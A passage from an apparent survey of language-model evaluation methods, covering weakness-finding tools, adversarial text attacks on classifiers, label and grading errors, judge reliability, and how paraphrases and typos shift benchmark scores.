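- They found weak branches in one part of a benchmark and measured accuracy on similar items in another part. Accuracy was low there too, and lower than for weaknesses that two competing methods had found.
- They simulated a model with ten known weaknesses. EvalTree usually recovered them more accurately than the other methods did.
- They trained models on new problems written to target the reported weaknesses. On MATH, accuracy rose 2.5 times as much as it did with the same number of general mathematics problems.

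The check on held-out items reduces the risk that the findings are due to chance. It still relies on a language model to select the items that test a given ability, so errors in that selection could affect the results. The training experiment relies less on such judgments because its final measure is accuracy on the whole test.

Zeng and colleagues also applied EvalTree to votes from Chatbot Arena. On a branch about sensitive communication, the small models Zephyr-7B and Alpaca 13B ranked well above GPT-4. Many of the prompts were toxic requests, and voters tended to prefer models that complied over models that refused, so GPT-4's low ranking reflected voters' preferences rather than a flaw in the model.

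### Slices drawn from the models' own behavior

EvalTree groups items by what they seem to require, but the same models may fail two items that look unrelated. *FailureScope* (Saban, 2026) grouped items mainly by which of 18 models got them right. It used 1,253 items from six benchmarks, and at least one leading model had failed each item. Of the 25 resulting groups, 86.7% contained items from more than one benchmark, and some contained both factual questions and programming tasks.

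The groups are not very distinct, scoring 0.12 on a scale from −1 to 1, where 1 means perfectly separated. To check that this was not chance, Saban shuffled each model's results 1,000 times, and no shuffle scored as high. But Saban kept the same groups for every shuffle, and the algorithm had chosen them to fit the original results, so groups fitted to pure noise would probably have passed too.

In a stronger test, Saban left out one model at a time, built the groups from the other 17, and used 50 items spread across the groups to rank the left-out model's weaknesses. This ranking had a correlation of 0.81 with the true one, compared with 0.34 for 50 random items and 0.64 for items spread evenly across benchmarks. With 100 items, the advantage over the benchmark-based sample disappeared, so the groups are useful mainly to someone who can run only a short test.

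Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks*, looked inside the model. They used a sparse autoencoder, a program that breaks a model's internal activity into thousands of separate concepts, each with a short label. An item can involve a concept strongly, weakly or not at all, so each concept's score is a weighted average:

score = sum of (correctness × activation) / sum of activations

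Suppose a concept has activations of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 on three items, and the model gets only the last two right. Its accuracy on the three is 67%, but its score for the concept is 0.2.

For Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, the weakest concepts across ten benchmarks included cooking times, checking for palindromes and politely rejecting inappropriate requests. The scores barely changed when the researchers repeatedly dropped a fifth of the items. An autoencoder made for a different model gave similar themes but a different list of concepts.

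Bohacek and colleagues acknowledge that a low score may only mean that a concept tends to appear in hard questions. Their method also misses any concept that the model doesn't represent at all, which could be where the model is weakest. The labels need checking too. One weak concept was labeled as adjusting image contrast, although this version of Llama only reads text. It turned out to respond to image metadata and Photoshop scripts.

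*BehaviorBox* (Tjuatja and Neubig, 2025) presents an automatic form of the pairwise analysis in ExplainaBoard, which Neubig helped to create. It compares how well two models predict each word of a large collection of text. The 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and OLMo 2 had almost the same perplexity per word (8.77 and 8.76), but comparisons between these two families found more distinct differences than any others in the study. For example, Llama was better at predicting quotation marks and tabs, and OLMo was better at predicting commas and semicolons.

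Tjuatja and Neubig then checked whether such differences also appear when the models write freely. For each of eight strings, they predicted which model would use it more often, and six predictions held in a sample of 500 texts from each model. Most of these differences are in style and formatting, so they are weak evidence of which model is more capable.

### Causes of failure and new questions

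Every slice described so far shows where a model fails, but may not explain why. A wrong answer to a question about differential equations could come from a misread question, an arithmetic mistake or a missing unit. *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas* (Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues, 2026) therefore grouped errors by cause. A language model compared each wrong answer with the reference answer and with other models' correct answers, and described the first serious mistake. It then sorted those descriptions into categories.

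Ashury-Tahan and colleagues used a model to derive 17 categories from about 7,000 errors that 83 models made on 35 datasets. Faulty logic was the most common category, followed by missing required elements, where the answer left out something the question had asked for. The researchers found little earlier work on this second kind of error. The categories depend on the judgment of the model that wrote them, and the first visible mistake in an answer may not have caused the failure.

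*ProbeLLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) writes new items, as TextFlint does, but uses each result to decide what to ask next. It starts with questions from an existing benchmark. A language model then writes either a question on a new topic or a variant of an earlier one, and the search returns more often to areas where the tested model has been failing. The program then groups the failures and compares them with similar questions that the tested model answered correctly, to find where each weakness stops.

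For the four models in one comparison, this gave 10 to 19 groups of failures, compared with 2 to 6 from existing benchmarks. Part of the increase may come from splitting the failures into smaller groups. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the number of groups rose from 2 to 11 while their average size fell from 114 to about 14. When the researchers mixed equal numbers of failures from both sources and grouped them again, few groups contained failures from both, which is better evidence that the search had found new kinds of failure.

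The 12 models in the main experiment got between 31% and 90% of the new questions wrong, depending on the model and the starting benchmark. Like attack success rates, these figures don't estimate how often the models fail in ordinary use. Also, 32% of Grok 4.1 Fast's failures and 51% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fit no group.

If a newly written question has a wrong reference answer, a correct response counts as a failure. Huang and colleagues limited the search to questions with definite answers, which the question-writing model could check by running code or searching the web. They also had people review a sample of the questions, answers and grading, and they report that the review supported their quality.

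## How to tell a model's failure from a faulty test

Altered test items can have wrong reference answers too. If a model's score falls after an edit, the drop counts against the model only if people can still read the new text, the reference answer is still right, and the grading accepts correct answers.

### Can people read the altered text?

Gui and colleagues had native speakers rate TextFlint's output. For each transformation and task, they took 100 pairs of original and altered texts, about 50,000 texts in all. Three of the speakers rated each text from 1 to 5 for grammaticality and for plausibility, meaning whether it makes sense and sounds like a native speaker wrote it. The table gives the ratings for five edits to name-finding tests, with the ten models' average drop in F1 on each.

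| Edit | Plausibility | Grammaticality | F1 points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConcatSent: joins several sentences | 4.14 → 3.54 | 3.84 → 3.81 | 2 |
| EntTypos: misspells the names | 3.57 → 3.50 | 3.59 → 3.54 | 9 |
| SwapLonger: uses longer names | 3.73 → 3.66 | 3.77 → 3.54 | 26 |
| OOV: uses unfamiliar names | 3.69 → 3.76 | 3.54 → 3.48 | 27 |
| CrossCategory: uses names from another category | 3.48 → 3.44 | 3.41 → 3.32 | 47 |

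ConcatSent lowered plausibility ratings the most, because it joins unrelated sentences, but it hardly affected the models' scores. CrossCategory halved the scores but barely changed the ratings. So garbled text is not a good explanation for the large drops in name finding.

The ratings are noisy, though. The five samples of unaltered text averaged between 3.48 and 4.14 for plausibility, a larger difference than any of these edits produced. ConcatSent's altered texts scored about the same as the others, so part of the drop in its rating may come from an unusually high rating for its originals. In another task, an edit that swaps in a person's age raised the grammaticality rating from 3.85 to 4.07 for no obvious reason.

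A bigger limitation is that neither scale measures whether the gold label is still correct. A rater could give full marks to "Terrible burgers, but crispy fries" even if the test still listed the opinion of the burgers as positive.

Testers can check the label by having people do the task themselves. In *Is BERT Really Robust?* (2019), the paper that introduced the TextFooler attack, volunteers classified a shuffled mix of original and altered sentences, and the researchers compared the two sets of answers. In *AdvExpander* (2020), a paper on a rival attack, crowd workers labelled some of TextFooler's altered items from QQP, a dataset of question pairs that may or may not be duplicates. The workers matched the gold label on only 71.5% of these items. The mismatches came mostly from bad synonyms, such as "mechanised" for "mechanical" in "mechanical engineer". A model that read these questions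 exactly as people do would also score about 71.5%.

### How wrong labels change a score

Suppose a task has two possible labels, and an edit leaves a fraction w of the items with the wrong one. If a model gives the truly correct answer a fraction a of the time, its measured accuracy is:

m = a(1 − w) + (1 − a)w

With a = 95% and w = 10%, m is 86%. The model appears to have lost nine points, although the edit did not affect it at all. A tester who has estimated w can solve for the true accuracy:

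a = (m − w) / (1 − 2w)

This assumes that the model is equally accurate on items with right and wrong labels. That assumption fails for attacks, because they search for items that the model gets "wrong", and an easy way to find one is to change a sentence's meaning so that its label no longer fits. Faulty items are therefore especially common among an attack's successes.

Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, measured how often this happens. They checked whether texts altered by TextFooler and GeneticAttack, two attacks that replace words with synonyms, met the attacks' stated goals of keeping the meaning, staying grammatical and looking unaltered. They asked people whether the changes preserved the meaning, on a scale where 4 meant "agree". TextFooler averaged 3.28 and GeneticAttack 2.70. Earlier studies had often asked whether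 two texts were "similar", which can be true of sentences with opposite meanings.

One review included the phrase "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride". TextFooler changed this to "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike", which counted as a successful attack because BERT no longer classified the review as positive. A grammar checker found more errors in the altered text than in the original for 50% of TextFooler's examples and 32% of GeneticAttack's. Judges shown a mix of real and altered sentences correctly told them apart 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

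The researchers then built a stricter version of TextFooler. They raised the minimum similarity between a word and its replacement from 0.5 to 0.9, where 1 is a perfect match. They also required each altered sentence to score as nearly identical in meaning to the original on an automatic measure, and they added the grammar checker. People now rated the altered reviews at about 4 for meaning, and the attack's success rate fell sharply.

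| Dataset | TextFooler succeeds | Stricter version succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| IMDB (film reviews) | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp (business reviews) | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| MR (single sentences from film reviews) | 86.6% | 10.6% |
| SNLI (inference) | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| MNLI (inference) | 95.1% | 14.8% |

The rule about similar words caused most of the fall. Removing only that rule raised the success rate back to between 53% and 87%, while removing the grammar check made almost no difference.

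The right-hand column probably understates how many texts have some valid variant that fools BERT, because a strict filter also blocks harmless substitutions. But the left-hand column clearly overstates BERT's weakness. Lax rules had also distorted comparisons between attacks. TextFooler's reported success rate was higher than GeneticAttack's, but when Morris and colleagues tested both search methods under the same rules, GeneticAttack's method did slightly better, though it needed over 40 times as many queries.

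### Filtering out the bad items

Testers can also let an attack run and have people discard the faulty results, instead of tightening the attack. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) did this in *Adversarial GLUE* for five tasks from GLUE, a popular set of language-understanding tests. They altered test items using a range of attacks on three models. An automatic filter kept an item only if it fooled all three, and word-level attacks could change at most 15% of the words. Five crowd workers then labeled each remaining item, and it stayed in the test only if at least four of them chose the original label.

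The paper's abstract overstates the share of altered items that changed the meaning or misled the annotators. It puts the share at around 90%, but 60–80% of the items never reached the annotators. The automatic filter had removed them for changing too many words or for fooling too few models, and an item that fools only one model may still be valid. Of the items the annotators did see, 30–40% failed because the annotators disagreed and another 20–30% because they agreed on a different label, so about half or more were still unusable.

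The finished benchmark, AdvGLUE, has much more trustworthy labels, but some are still open to dispute. A randomly chosen worker agreed with the majority on 85–92% of the filtered items, depending on the task, so a perfect score may not be a realistic target. ELECTRA, a successor to BERT, averaged 93 on GLUE and 42 on AdvGLUE. Low scores are partly a result of how the items were selected, since Wang and colleagues kept only attack items that had already fooled three similar models. AdvGLUE is therefore better for comparing models than for estimating how often one will fail in use.

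Human filtering is slow, and someone has to repeat it for every new set of items. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *From Adversarial Arms Race to Model-centric Evaluation*, proposed an automatic alternative in a toolkit called RobTest. Their annotators judged only 20% of the items from a synonym attack valid, 25.5% from an attack that picks replacements to suit the context, and 31.5% from a typing-error attack. One attack changed "I love the way" to "I hate the way" at the start of a positive review but kept the positive label.

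Chen and colleagues criticize TextFlint and a similar toolkit for filtering every kind of edit by one similarity threshold. Such a filter may throw out "I love the way that it took chancs", which looks odd to a program but is easy to read and typical of real users. RobTest measures how much each item has changed, in a way that suits the kind of edit, and gives lightly altered items more weight. If θ₁ is the model's score on the most heavily altered items and θₙ its score on the most lightly altered, the calculation starts with V₁ = θ₁ and continues:

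Vₜ = βVₜ₋₁ + (1 − β)θₜ

With β = 0.5 and scores of 40%, 60% and 80% from heavy to light alteration, the running value goes from 40% to 50% to 65%, compared with a plain average of 60%. Chen and colleagues write that a smaller β puts more emphasis on heavily altered text, but in their formula it puts less.

The RobTest paper reports that human annotation supports its assumption that lighter edits are more often valid. But even a one-word edit can make a variant invalid, as when "love" becomes "hate". Faulty variants matter most for RobTest's worst-case score. RobTest generates at least 100 variants of each item at each level of change, and the worst-case score credits the model only if it gets all of them right, so a single faulty variant can make the model fail the whole item. The same variant would lower the average-case score, the share of variants answered correctly, by only about one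 point for that item.

### Errors that were there from the start

Sometimes the original test is wrong. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) examined samples from 15 older benchmarks on which leading models made few mistakes. Many people assumed that the remaining mistakes were faults in the tests. The researchers gave every question to several models and inspected by hand any question that at least one model got wrong. They corrected wrong labels, removed questions with no clear answer, and called the revised versions "platinum" benchmarks.

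In one faulty arithmetic problem, there are ten stalls of cows, but more cows are then divided among "the twenty stalls". In another, there are 14 bags of cookies, but the listed answer to how many bags there are is 2. Vendrow and colleagues report that 5% of the questions in GSM8k, a set of school arithmetic problems, are faulty, but they count 26 bad questions and one wrong label out of 300, which is 9%.

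| Benchmark | Average errors per model, before → after cleaning | Share of errors due to the benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| SVAMP (simple arithmetic stories) | 18.8 → 4.3 | 77% |
| GSM8k | 10.1 → 5.2 | 48% |
| Winograd (what a pronoun refers to) | 16.6 → 15.0 | 10% |

Most of the apparent mistakes on SVAMP were noise, as commonly assumed, but about half of those on GSM8k and most of those on Winograd were real. Cleaning the data also revealed some odd failures. When the researchers wrote more questions of the form "What happened second", followed by two events, three models named the first event over 85% of the time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes correctly calculated that a school trip needed exactly 737 buses, then rounded up to 738. All of the models date from January 2025 or earlier, so newer models may no longer make these mistakes.

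The cleaning method misses any faulty question on which every model gave the listed answer. But on 100 mathematics questions that human experts had also reviewed for another project, its labels differed from theirs only once. In that case, Vendrow and colleagues found that the expert had changed a right answer to a wrong one.

Label errors already in the original test tend to hide a loss of robustness, while errors that an edit introduces exaggerate it. If 10% of the labels in a two-label task are wrong both before and after the edit, both scores move toward 50%, and a true drop of 20 points shows up as 16. When a fraction w of the labels is wrong, the measured drop is the true drop multiplied by 1 − 2w.

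A dataset's labeling rules can have a similar effect even if nobody made a mistake, as when Google's name-finding service lost points for marking names inside longer names. An edit can add to the problem by creating more of these inner names. When SwapLonger spells out "USTC", the full name contains "China", so such a service may mark that too and lose more points. Google's score fell by only six points on that edit, so the effect was probably small.

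### Does the scoring recognize a right answer?

Even with a readable question and a correct label, a grading program may fail to recognize the answer. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that this explains much of the evidence that language models are sensitive to the wording of their prompts. They criticize two common scoring methods:

- Rigid matching compares the model's words with the reference. Under one such rule, "Fifty years" gets an F1 of only 0.5 when the reference answer is "50 years".
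- Likelihood scoring, used for multiple-choice questions, ignores what the model would write. The tester compares the probabilities the model assigns to the answer options and takes the highest. If the prompt has led the model to start with a phrase such as "I have chosen option", those probabilities may be a poor guide to the answer it would have given.

Hua and colleagues tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates each. A template is the text around a question, and theirs differed in the instructions, in whether the options were labeled with letters or numbers, and in how the model was told to reply. They scored the answers in the usual way where they could, then had another language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, decide whether each response matched the reference answer.

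The largest change came on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. With likelihood scoring, the accuracy of Google's small open model Gemma 2 ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, the standard deviation was half a point. (The paper also gives a range of 17 points with the judge, but 12 scores with so small a standard deviation can't be more than about 2.5 points apart, so this is probably a misprint for 1.7.)

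Template choice also affected which model ranked first. Hua and colleagues ranked the models under each template and computed the average correlation between rankings, where 1 means the order never changed and 0 means the rankings were unrelated. Likelihood scoring was possible only for the four open models.

| Benchmark | Likelihood scoring, 4 models | Judge, same 4 models | Judge, all 7 models |
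|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| OpenbookQA (elementary science) | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.94 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.90 |

The fair comparison is between the first two columns of numbers. Adding three commercial models makes the rankings look steadier, probably because those models nearly always outranked the small open ones. On GPQA, the order of the four open models changed a good deal between templates, even with the judge.

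On the mathematics benchmark MATH, the rankings had a correlation of 0.96 with either scoring method. The conventional scorer simplifies expressions and checks whether they are mathematically equivalent, so it already accepted right answers in different forms. This supports the view that bad scoring was the problem elsewhere, and it means testers don't always need an AI judge.

To check Gemini's grading, three students graded 600 answers from each benchmark, covering 50 questions under all 12 templates. They agreed closely with Gemini, but they also found that the model was consistently right or consistently wrong on only 73% of the questions, and on 52% for GPQA. Hua and colleagues treat 73% as evidence of stability, and the measure is demanding, since a question fails it if even one of the 12 templates gives a different result. Still, average accuracy can stay level while individual answers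 change in both directions. The paper's evidence that scoring exaggerates prompt sensitivity is strong for averages but weaker for single questions, which matter more to someone relying on a single answer. The researchers varied only the template, so their results do not cover rewording of the question itself.

### Is the judge reliable?

A language model used to judge answers may itself be sensitive to wording. Hua and colleagues gave their judge the same instructions throughout each benchmark, so their main experiment could not detect this. They did try a second judge, GPT-4o mini, on ARC-Challenge and got nearly identical results.

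In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) gave 25 judges 880 items, each with two versions of the instructions, such as "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?" Each judge saw each version twice. If a judge agrees with itself 97% of the time on identical instructions and 93% of the time across the two versions, then the rewording accounts for four points of disagreement and the judge's own randomness accounts for the other three. They set aside any result where a judge agreed with itself less than 90% of the time, because an erratic judge already disagrees with itself so often that rewording may add little disagreement, which can make the judge look insensitive to wording.

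Rewording reduced agreement on all four tasks, and on two of them the drop was larger than the amount the researchers had set as practically important. Rating a summary's coherence from 1 to 5 was the least stable task, with an effect about three times as large as that on the next least stable task. In a much smaller test, *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models preferred the same answer under two equivalent prompts on only eight and seven out of ten questions, respectively.

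These results limit the case for AI judges more than they undermine Hua and colleagues' findings, because checking a response against a known reference is easier than rating coherence or choosing the better of two answers. Testers who use a judge for open-ended ratings have more reason to doubt its results.

Bellibatlu and colleagues had to withdraw an earlier version of their benchmark because it was faulty. It always put the correct candidate first, so a judge that always answered "A" looked perfect. One set of instructions also reversed the meaning of yes and no, which made every judge seem more sensitive to wording than it was.

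### Checking a reported drop

A tester with access to the items and the model's answers can check most of this in an afternoon:

1. Run the unaltered items twice with the same settings. If 3% of the results change anyway, a similar rate of change after an edit means little.
2. Read the model's full responses to about 50 items that it got right before the edit and wrong after it. If some are correct answers in an unexpected form, fix the scoring and recompute both scores.
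3. Draw 100 altered items at random, including ones the model got right. Have at least two people answer them without seeing the gold labels, and do the same for the originals.
4. Remove items that people can't agree on, and correct the labels that they agree are wrong. Compare the model's scores on the original and altered versions of the items that remain.
5. If there are too few items left for a useful comparison, estimate the effect of wrong labels on the full test instead.

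Suppose accuracy on a two-label task falls from 94% to 74%, the original labels are correct, and readers who check 100 of the altered items find that 10 have the wrong label. The corrected accuracy is (0.74 − 0.10) / 0.80 = 80%, so the model lost about 14 points, not 20. With only 100 items checked, the true share of wrong labels could be from about 4% to 16%, so the real loss could be between about 9 and 18 points.

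## How newer language models respond to reworded questions

In 2026, several research groups tested models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on altered versions of well-known benchmarks. Careful paraphrases usually changed a model's average score by no more than a few points, while large numbers of typing errors lowered it more. Results on individual questions changed much more often than the averages did. Some of those changes came from rewordings that had lost or distorted part of the question, so the checks for faulty tests matter as much for these models as they did for BERT.

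### What an edit costs on average

Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, edited the questions of eight benchmarks and tested two commercial models and six open ones. Six of the benchmarks are multiple-choice tests, including MMLU, which covers many school and university subjects, and GPQA, which has graduate-level science questions. The other two are GSM8k, the set of school arithmetic problems, and HumanEval, which asks for short computer programs. The edits fall into four groups:

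- word-level noise, such as typos, extra spaces, split words and missing "stopwords" like "of" and "to"
- padding, which puts five spaces, quotation marks or line breaks at each end of the prompt
- added text, such as a persona or an emotional appeal
- paraphrases written by GPT-4o

The table gives each model's average accuracy on the six multiple-choice tests and the points it lost in each group.

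| Model | Original accuracy | Word-level noise | Padding | Added text | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.6% | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 | 74.0% | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 81.5% | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 78.5% | 8.5 | 16.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Qwen3 4B | 75.7% | 9.3 | 7.2 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.4% | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 64.7% | 7.1 | 10.5 | 5.3 | 0.0 |
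| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.5% | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Each figure comes from a single run and is the drop from the edit in the group that lowered that model's score most. Claude's 6.5-point drop came from random stretches of extra spaces. Over all six word-level edits, Claude lost an average of 3.2 points and GPT-5 lost an average of 5.5. The typing errors were also much more frequent than most people's, since the default setting is meant to misspell about half the words.

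GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, which may explain why it scored below Qwen3 32B even on the original questions. It lost 5.7 points when the questions were paraphrased, while no other model lost more than about a point. The size of that drop is uncertain, because resampling the six benchmarks gives a range from 0.7 to 12.4 points, so one or two benchmarks may account for most of the drop.

Some of the padding results probably reflect answers the grading program could not read. Quotation marks around the prompt cut Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy from 43% to 22%, and from 33% to 11% when the prompt also contained solved examples. Both reduced scores are below the roughly 25% expected from random guessing on four-option questions. The grading program accepts only an answer inside a particular tag, so the model must often have left out the tag or given no answer.

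Romanou and colleagues ran the programming and arithmetic tests on two open models. Word-level noise cut Qwen3 32B's score on HumanEval from 37% to 1%, and Llama 3.3 70B's from 48% to 2%. The models copied the broken spacing into their programs, writing lines such as "return numbe r - i nt(numbe r)". The logic is right, but the program won't run. This is a failure for anyone who wants working code, though it shows little about whether the models can program.

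Romanou and colleagues had GPT-5 check whether 2,400 questions altered by the four riskiest edits (typos, deleted stopwords, split words and merged words) were still answerable. It judged that 99.8% still contained everything needed to reach the gold answer. Three experts labeled a smaller sample and agreed with GPT-5 94% of the time. Wrong gold labels are therefore an unlikely cause of these drops. The check doesn't measure how well people would do on the same questions, and they might also have trouble with a physics problem if half its words were misspelled.

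A single edit changed the order of the six open models in 63% of cases, though even one swap between neighbors counts as a change. Such a swap gives a rank correlation of 0.94 with the original order, and three swaps between separate pairs of neighbors give 0.83. Most edits produced average correlations between 0.80 and 0.91. The average was clearly lower only for quotation marks (0.67) and line breaks (0.63).

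### Synonyms and technical terms

Paraphrases by GPT-4o did little harm to most models' scores in Brittlebench, but another study found that replacing words with synonyms did much more. In *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026) tested 23 models on MMLU, SQuAD (a reading comprehension test) and AMEGA, where models answer questions about patients and a grader checks the answers against clinical guidelines. They used Llama 3.3 70B to make two kinds of rewrite, one that replaced words with synonyms and one that changed only the sentence structure, for example from active to passive.

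| Benchmark | Average loss from synonyms | Average loss from sentence structure |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (accuracy) | 7.72 | 1.64 |
| SQuAD (F1) | 3.38 | 2.72 |
| AMEGA (score out of 50) | 1.25 | 0.54 |

Kostić and colleagues conclude that models depend more on surface word patterns than on an abstract understanding of grammar. Their example suggests a simpler explanation for part of the MMLU result. The original question is which approach expresses Abraham Maslow's idea that some motives matter more for survival than others, and the answer is "Hierarchy of needs". The reworded version changes this answer to "Ladder of necessities" and changes one of the wrong options, "Expectancy-value", to "Anticipation-benefit". The original phrases are names of theories, so replacing them removes information that the question was meant to test, and a psychology student might hesitate over the new version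 too.

Llama's instructions were to keep technical terms, but it evidently didn't always do so, and the paper reports no human check of the rewrites. In Brittlebench, about 98% of human annotators' ratings of the paraphrases were 4 or 5 out of 5, and paraphrases that changed the vocabulary lowered scores by less than a point for every model except GPT-5. The two studies used different benchmarks and mostly different models, but the gap between their results still suggests that the quality of the rewriting matters a great deal.

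Kostić and colleagues also report that larger models lost more accuracy on MMLU, with a correlation of 0.84 between size and loss, and take this as evidence that scale can reduce robustness. But a model that is mostly guessing has little accuracy to lose. Gemma 3 1B lost only 2.7 points from synonyms because it started at 39%, where guessing gives 25%. That loss is a fifth of its above-chance accuracy. GPT-OSS-120b lost 9.7 points from 86%, which is about a sixth of its above-chance accuracy.

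Some tests of this kind change more than the wording. GSM-Symbolic, by Mirzadeh and colleagues, generates variants of school arithmetic problems from templates. According to Kostić and colleagues, its main finding is that models are highly sensitive to surface changes, especially new numbers. A new number usually changes the correct answer, so this is a label-changing transformation. It can also make the arithmetic harder. A lower score on such variants might mean that a model had memorized the original answers, or only that it makes more mistakes on 47 × 38 than on 5 × 4. A paraphrase that keeps every number avoids that ambiguity.

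### Answers that change while the average stays put

Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, looked at what happens to individual questions. They tested 13 models on four datasets: GSM8k, a set of harder mathematics problems called MATH-500, short factual questions from SimpleQA, and TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions. GPT-4.1 mini wrote several paraphrases of each question. The researchers discarded any that shared too many words with the original, and any that failed either of two automatic checks for equivalent meaning. They then scored each model in four ways:

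- Original accuracy is the share of questions the model gets right in the benchmark's own wording.
- Average accuracy is the mean share of wordings it gets right per question.
- All-wordings accuracy counts a question only if the model is right on every wording.
- Any-wording accuracy counts a question if the model is right on at least one.

The results on TruthfulQA show how far apart these can be.

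| Model | All wordings | Original | Average | Any wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 58.5% | 76.3% | 73.7% | 85.7% |
| Qwen3 32B | 44.1% | 65.2% | 61.3% | 75.5% |
| GPT-4o | 40.2% | 56.6% | 55.8% | 72.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 13.1% | 28.8% | 29.6% | 51.0% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 7.0% | 16.9% | 18.3% | 37.4% |

Original accuracy must fall between all-wordings accuracy and any-wording accuracy, because the original wording is one of those tested. If all-wordings accuracy measures dependable performance and any-wording accuracy measures the model's ceiling, GPT-4.1's original score overstates its dependable performance by about 18 points and understates its ceiling by about 9. The other models' single scores err in the same directions. For every model in the table, average accuracy across wordings is close to the original score, so the original score is a good estimate of how often a model will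 be right on a randomly worded question.

The average can stay level because flips in opposite directions cancel out. Faghih and colleagues also took a majority vote of the model's answers across the wordings of each question and compared it with the answer to the original wording. For Qwen3 1.7B on TruthfulQA, both methods gave an accuracy of 16.9%, but the result differed on 23% of the questions.

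The 23% includes any change among the graders' three labels: correct, incorrect and not attempted. The model got 65 of 385 questions right in their original wording. Under the majority vote, it lost 22 of those and gained 22 others, so about 11% of the questions changed between correct and not correct. The remaining changes were between wrong answers and refusals to answer. These can still matter to a user, since a confident wrong answer is usually worse than "I don't know".

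Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested more than twenty models in a follow-up, *Revealing what benchmark scores hide*. For the median model, the result on the original wording was the opposite of the result on most other wordings for 15% of TruthfulQA questions and 11% of MMLU questions. Because of these flips, an analyst who studied those questions one by one to learn what the model can't do would draw the wrong conclusion about each of them.

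### More wordings, wider bounds

Each wording a tester adds can only lower all-wordings accuracy, since it gives the model another chance to fail, and can only raise any-wording accuracy. If a model has an independent 10% chance of failing on each wording, its average accuracy is 90% however many wordings the tester uses, but its all-wordings accuracy is 81% with two wordings, 35% with ten and 12% with twenty. Its any-wording accuracy is already 99% with two.

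*The Wording Effect* (Thakur, An and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open models on an average of about 20 rewordings per problem. Phi-4, a small model from Microsoft, solved 93.4% of GSM8k problems in their original wording, 38.2% in every wording and 99.2% in at least one. Across all models and three benchmarks, the gap between the share solved in at least one wording and the share solved in every wording averaged 74.7 percentage points. With the full set of rewordings, 67% of problems showed at least one flip. Testing one randomly chosen rewording per problem would have found only 30% of those problems, and testing five would have found 74%.

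A model that starts at 95% can gain at most 5 points from rewording but can lose up to 95. This mostly explains why the best models lose far more from rewording than they gain, which Thakur and colleagues take as evidence that those models depend most on wording. GPT-OSS-20B, the strongest model on GSM8k, lost 57 points in the worst case, compared with 46 for Mistral 7B. But GPT-OSS-20B kept 40% of its correct answers under every wording, while Mistral kept only 6%.

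Some of the rewordings are also doubtful. The most damaging kind rewrites a problem as a series of smaller questions, and it turned 49% of correct answers into wrong ones. In the example that Thakur and colleagues print, a problem about the thickness of four books becomes a list of questions such as "What is the thickness of the third book?" Phi-4 replied that it didn't have enough information. The printed part of the rewording contains no measurements, so Phi-4 may have been right. Language models checked the rewordings and graded the answers, and the researchers acknowledge that they did not compare the checks or the grades with human judgment.

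Brittlebench also reports much lower scores on the original GSM8k problems than *Same Question, Different Answers* does. Qwen3 8B solved 48% of them in Brittlebench and 93% in the other study, while Qwen3 32B solved 65% and 94%. The studies used different samples of problems, but that can't plausibly explain gaps of 45 and 29 points. Something in Brittlebench's prompts, settings or grading must have lowered these models' scores substantially even on the original wording, and the same problem could exaggerate their sensitivity to rewording.

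A tester can avoid the problem of moving bounds by fixing the number of wordings in the measure. If a model is right on a fraction a of a question's wordings, the chance that k random wordings all succeed, and the chance that at least one does, are:

all k succeed: aᵏ

at least one succeeds: 1 − (1 − a)ᵏ

When only a limited set of wordings is available, counting the possible draws is more accurate. Suppose a model gets 8 of a question's 10 wordings right. There are 252 ways to draw five wordings from the ten, and 56 of them contain only successes, so the chance that all five succeed is 22%. The chance that at least one succeeds is 100%, because only two wordings fail. The tester then averages each of these chances over all the questions. Having twenty wordings per question would let the tester estimate the same chances more precisely.

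Faghih and colleagues used this method with k = 5 in their follow-up. On BFCL, a test of whether models call software tools correctly, GPT-5.4-Mini and the small open model Qwen3 1.7B had nearly the same average accuracy across wordings, but GPT-5.4-Mini was 9.6 points ahead when all five wordings had to succeed and 6.8 points behind when one success was enough. GPT-5.4-Mini would be the better choice for a company that sends tool calls without checking them. Someone who can check each call and rephrase the request might do better with the smaller model.

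### How much of the variance comes from wording

Romanou and colleagues measure sensitivity to wording in a different way. They score each answer 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong, and divide the variance of those scores into two parts. The first part comes from differences between items, because some are harder than others. The second arises within items, when only the wording or format changes:

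total variance = variance of the items' mean scores + average variance within items

If the model gets an item right on a fraction p of its wordings, the item's variance is p(1 − p). The variance is zero if the model is always right or always wrong, and largest, at 0.25, if it is right half the time. The table shows the calculation for four items.

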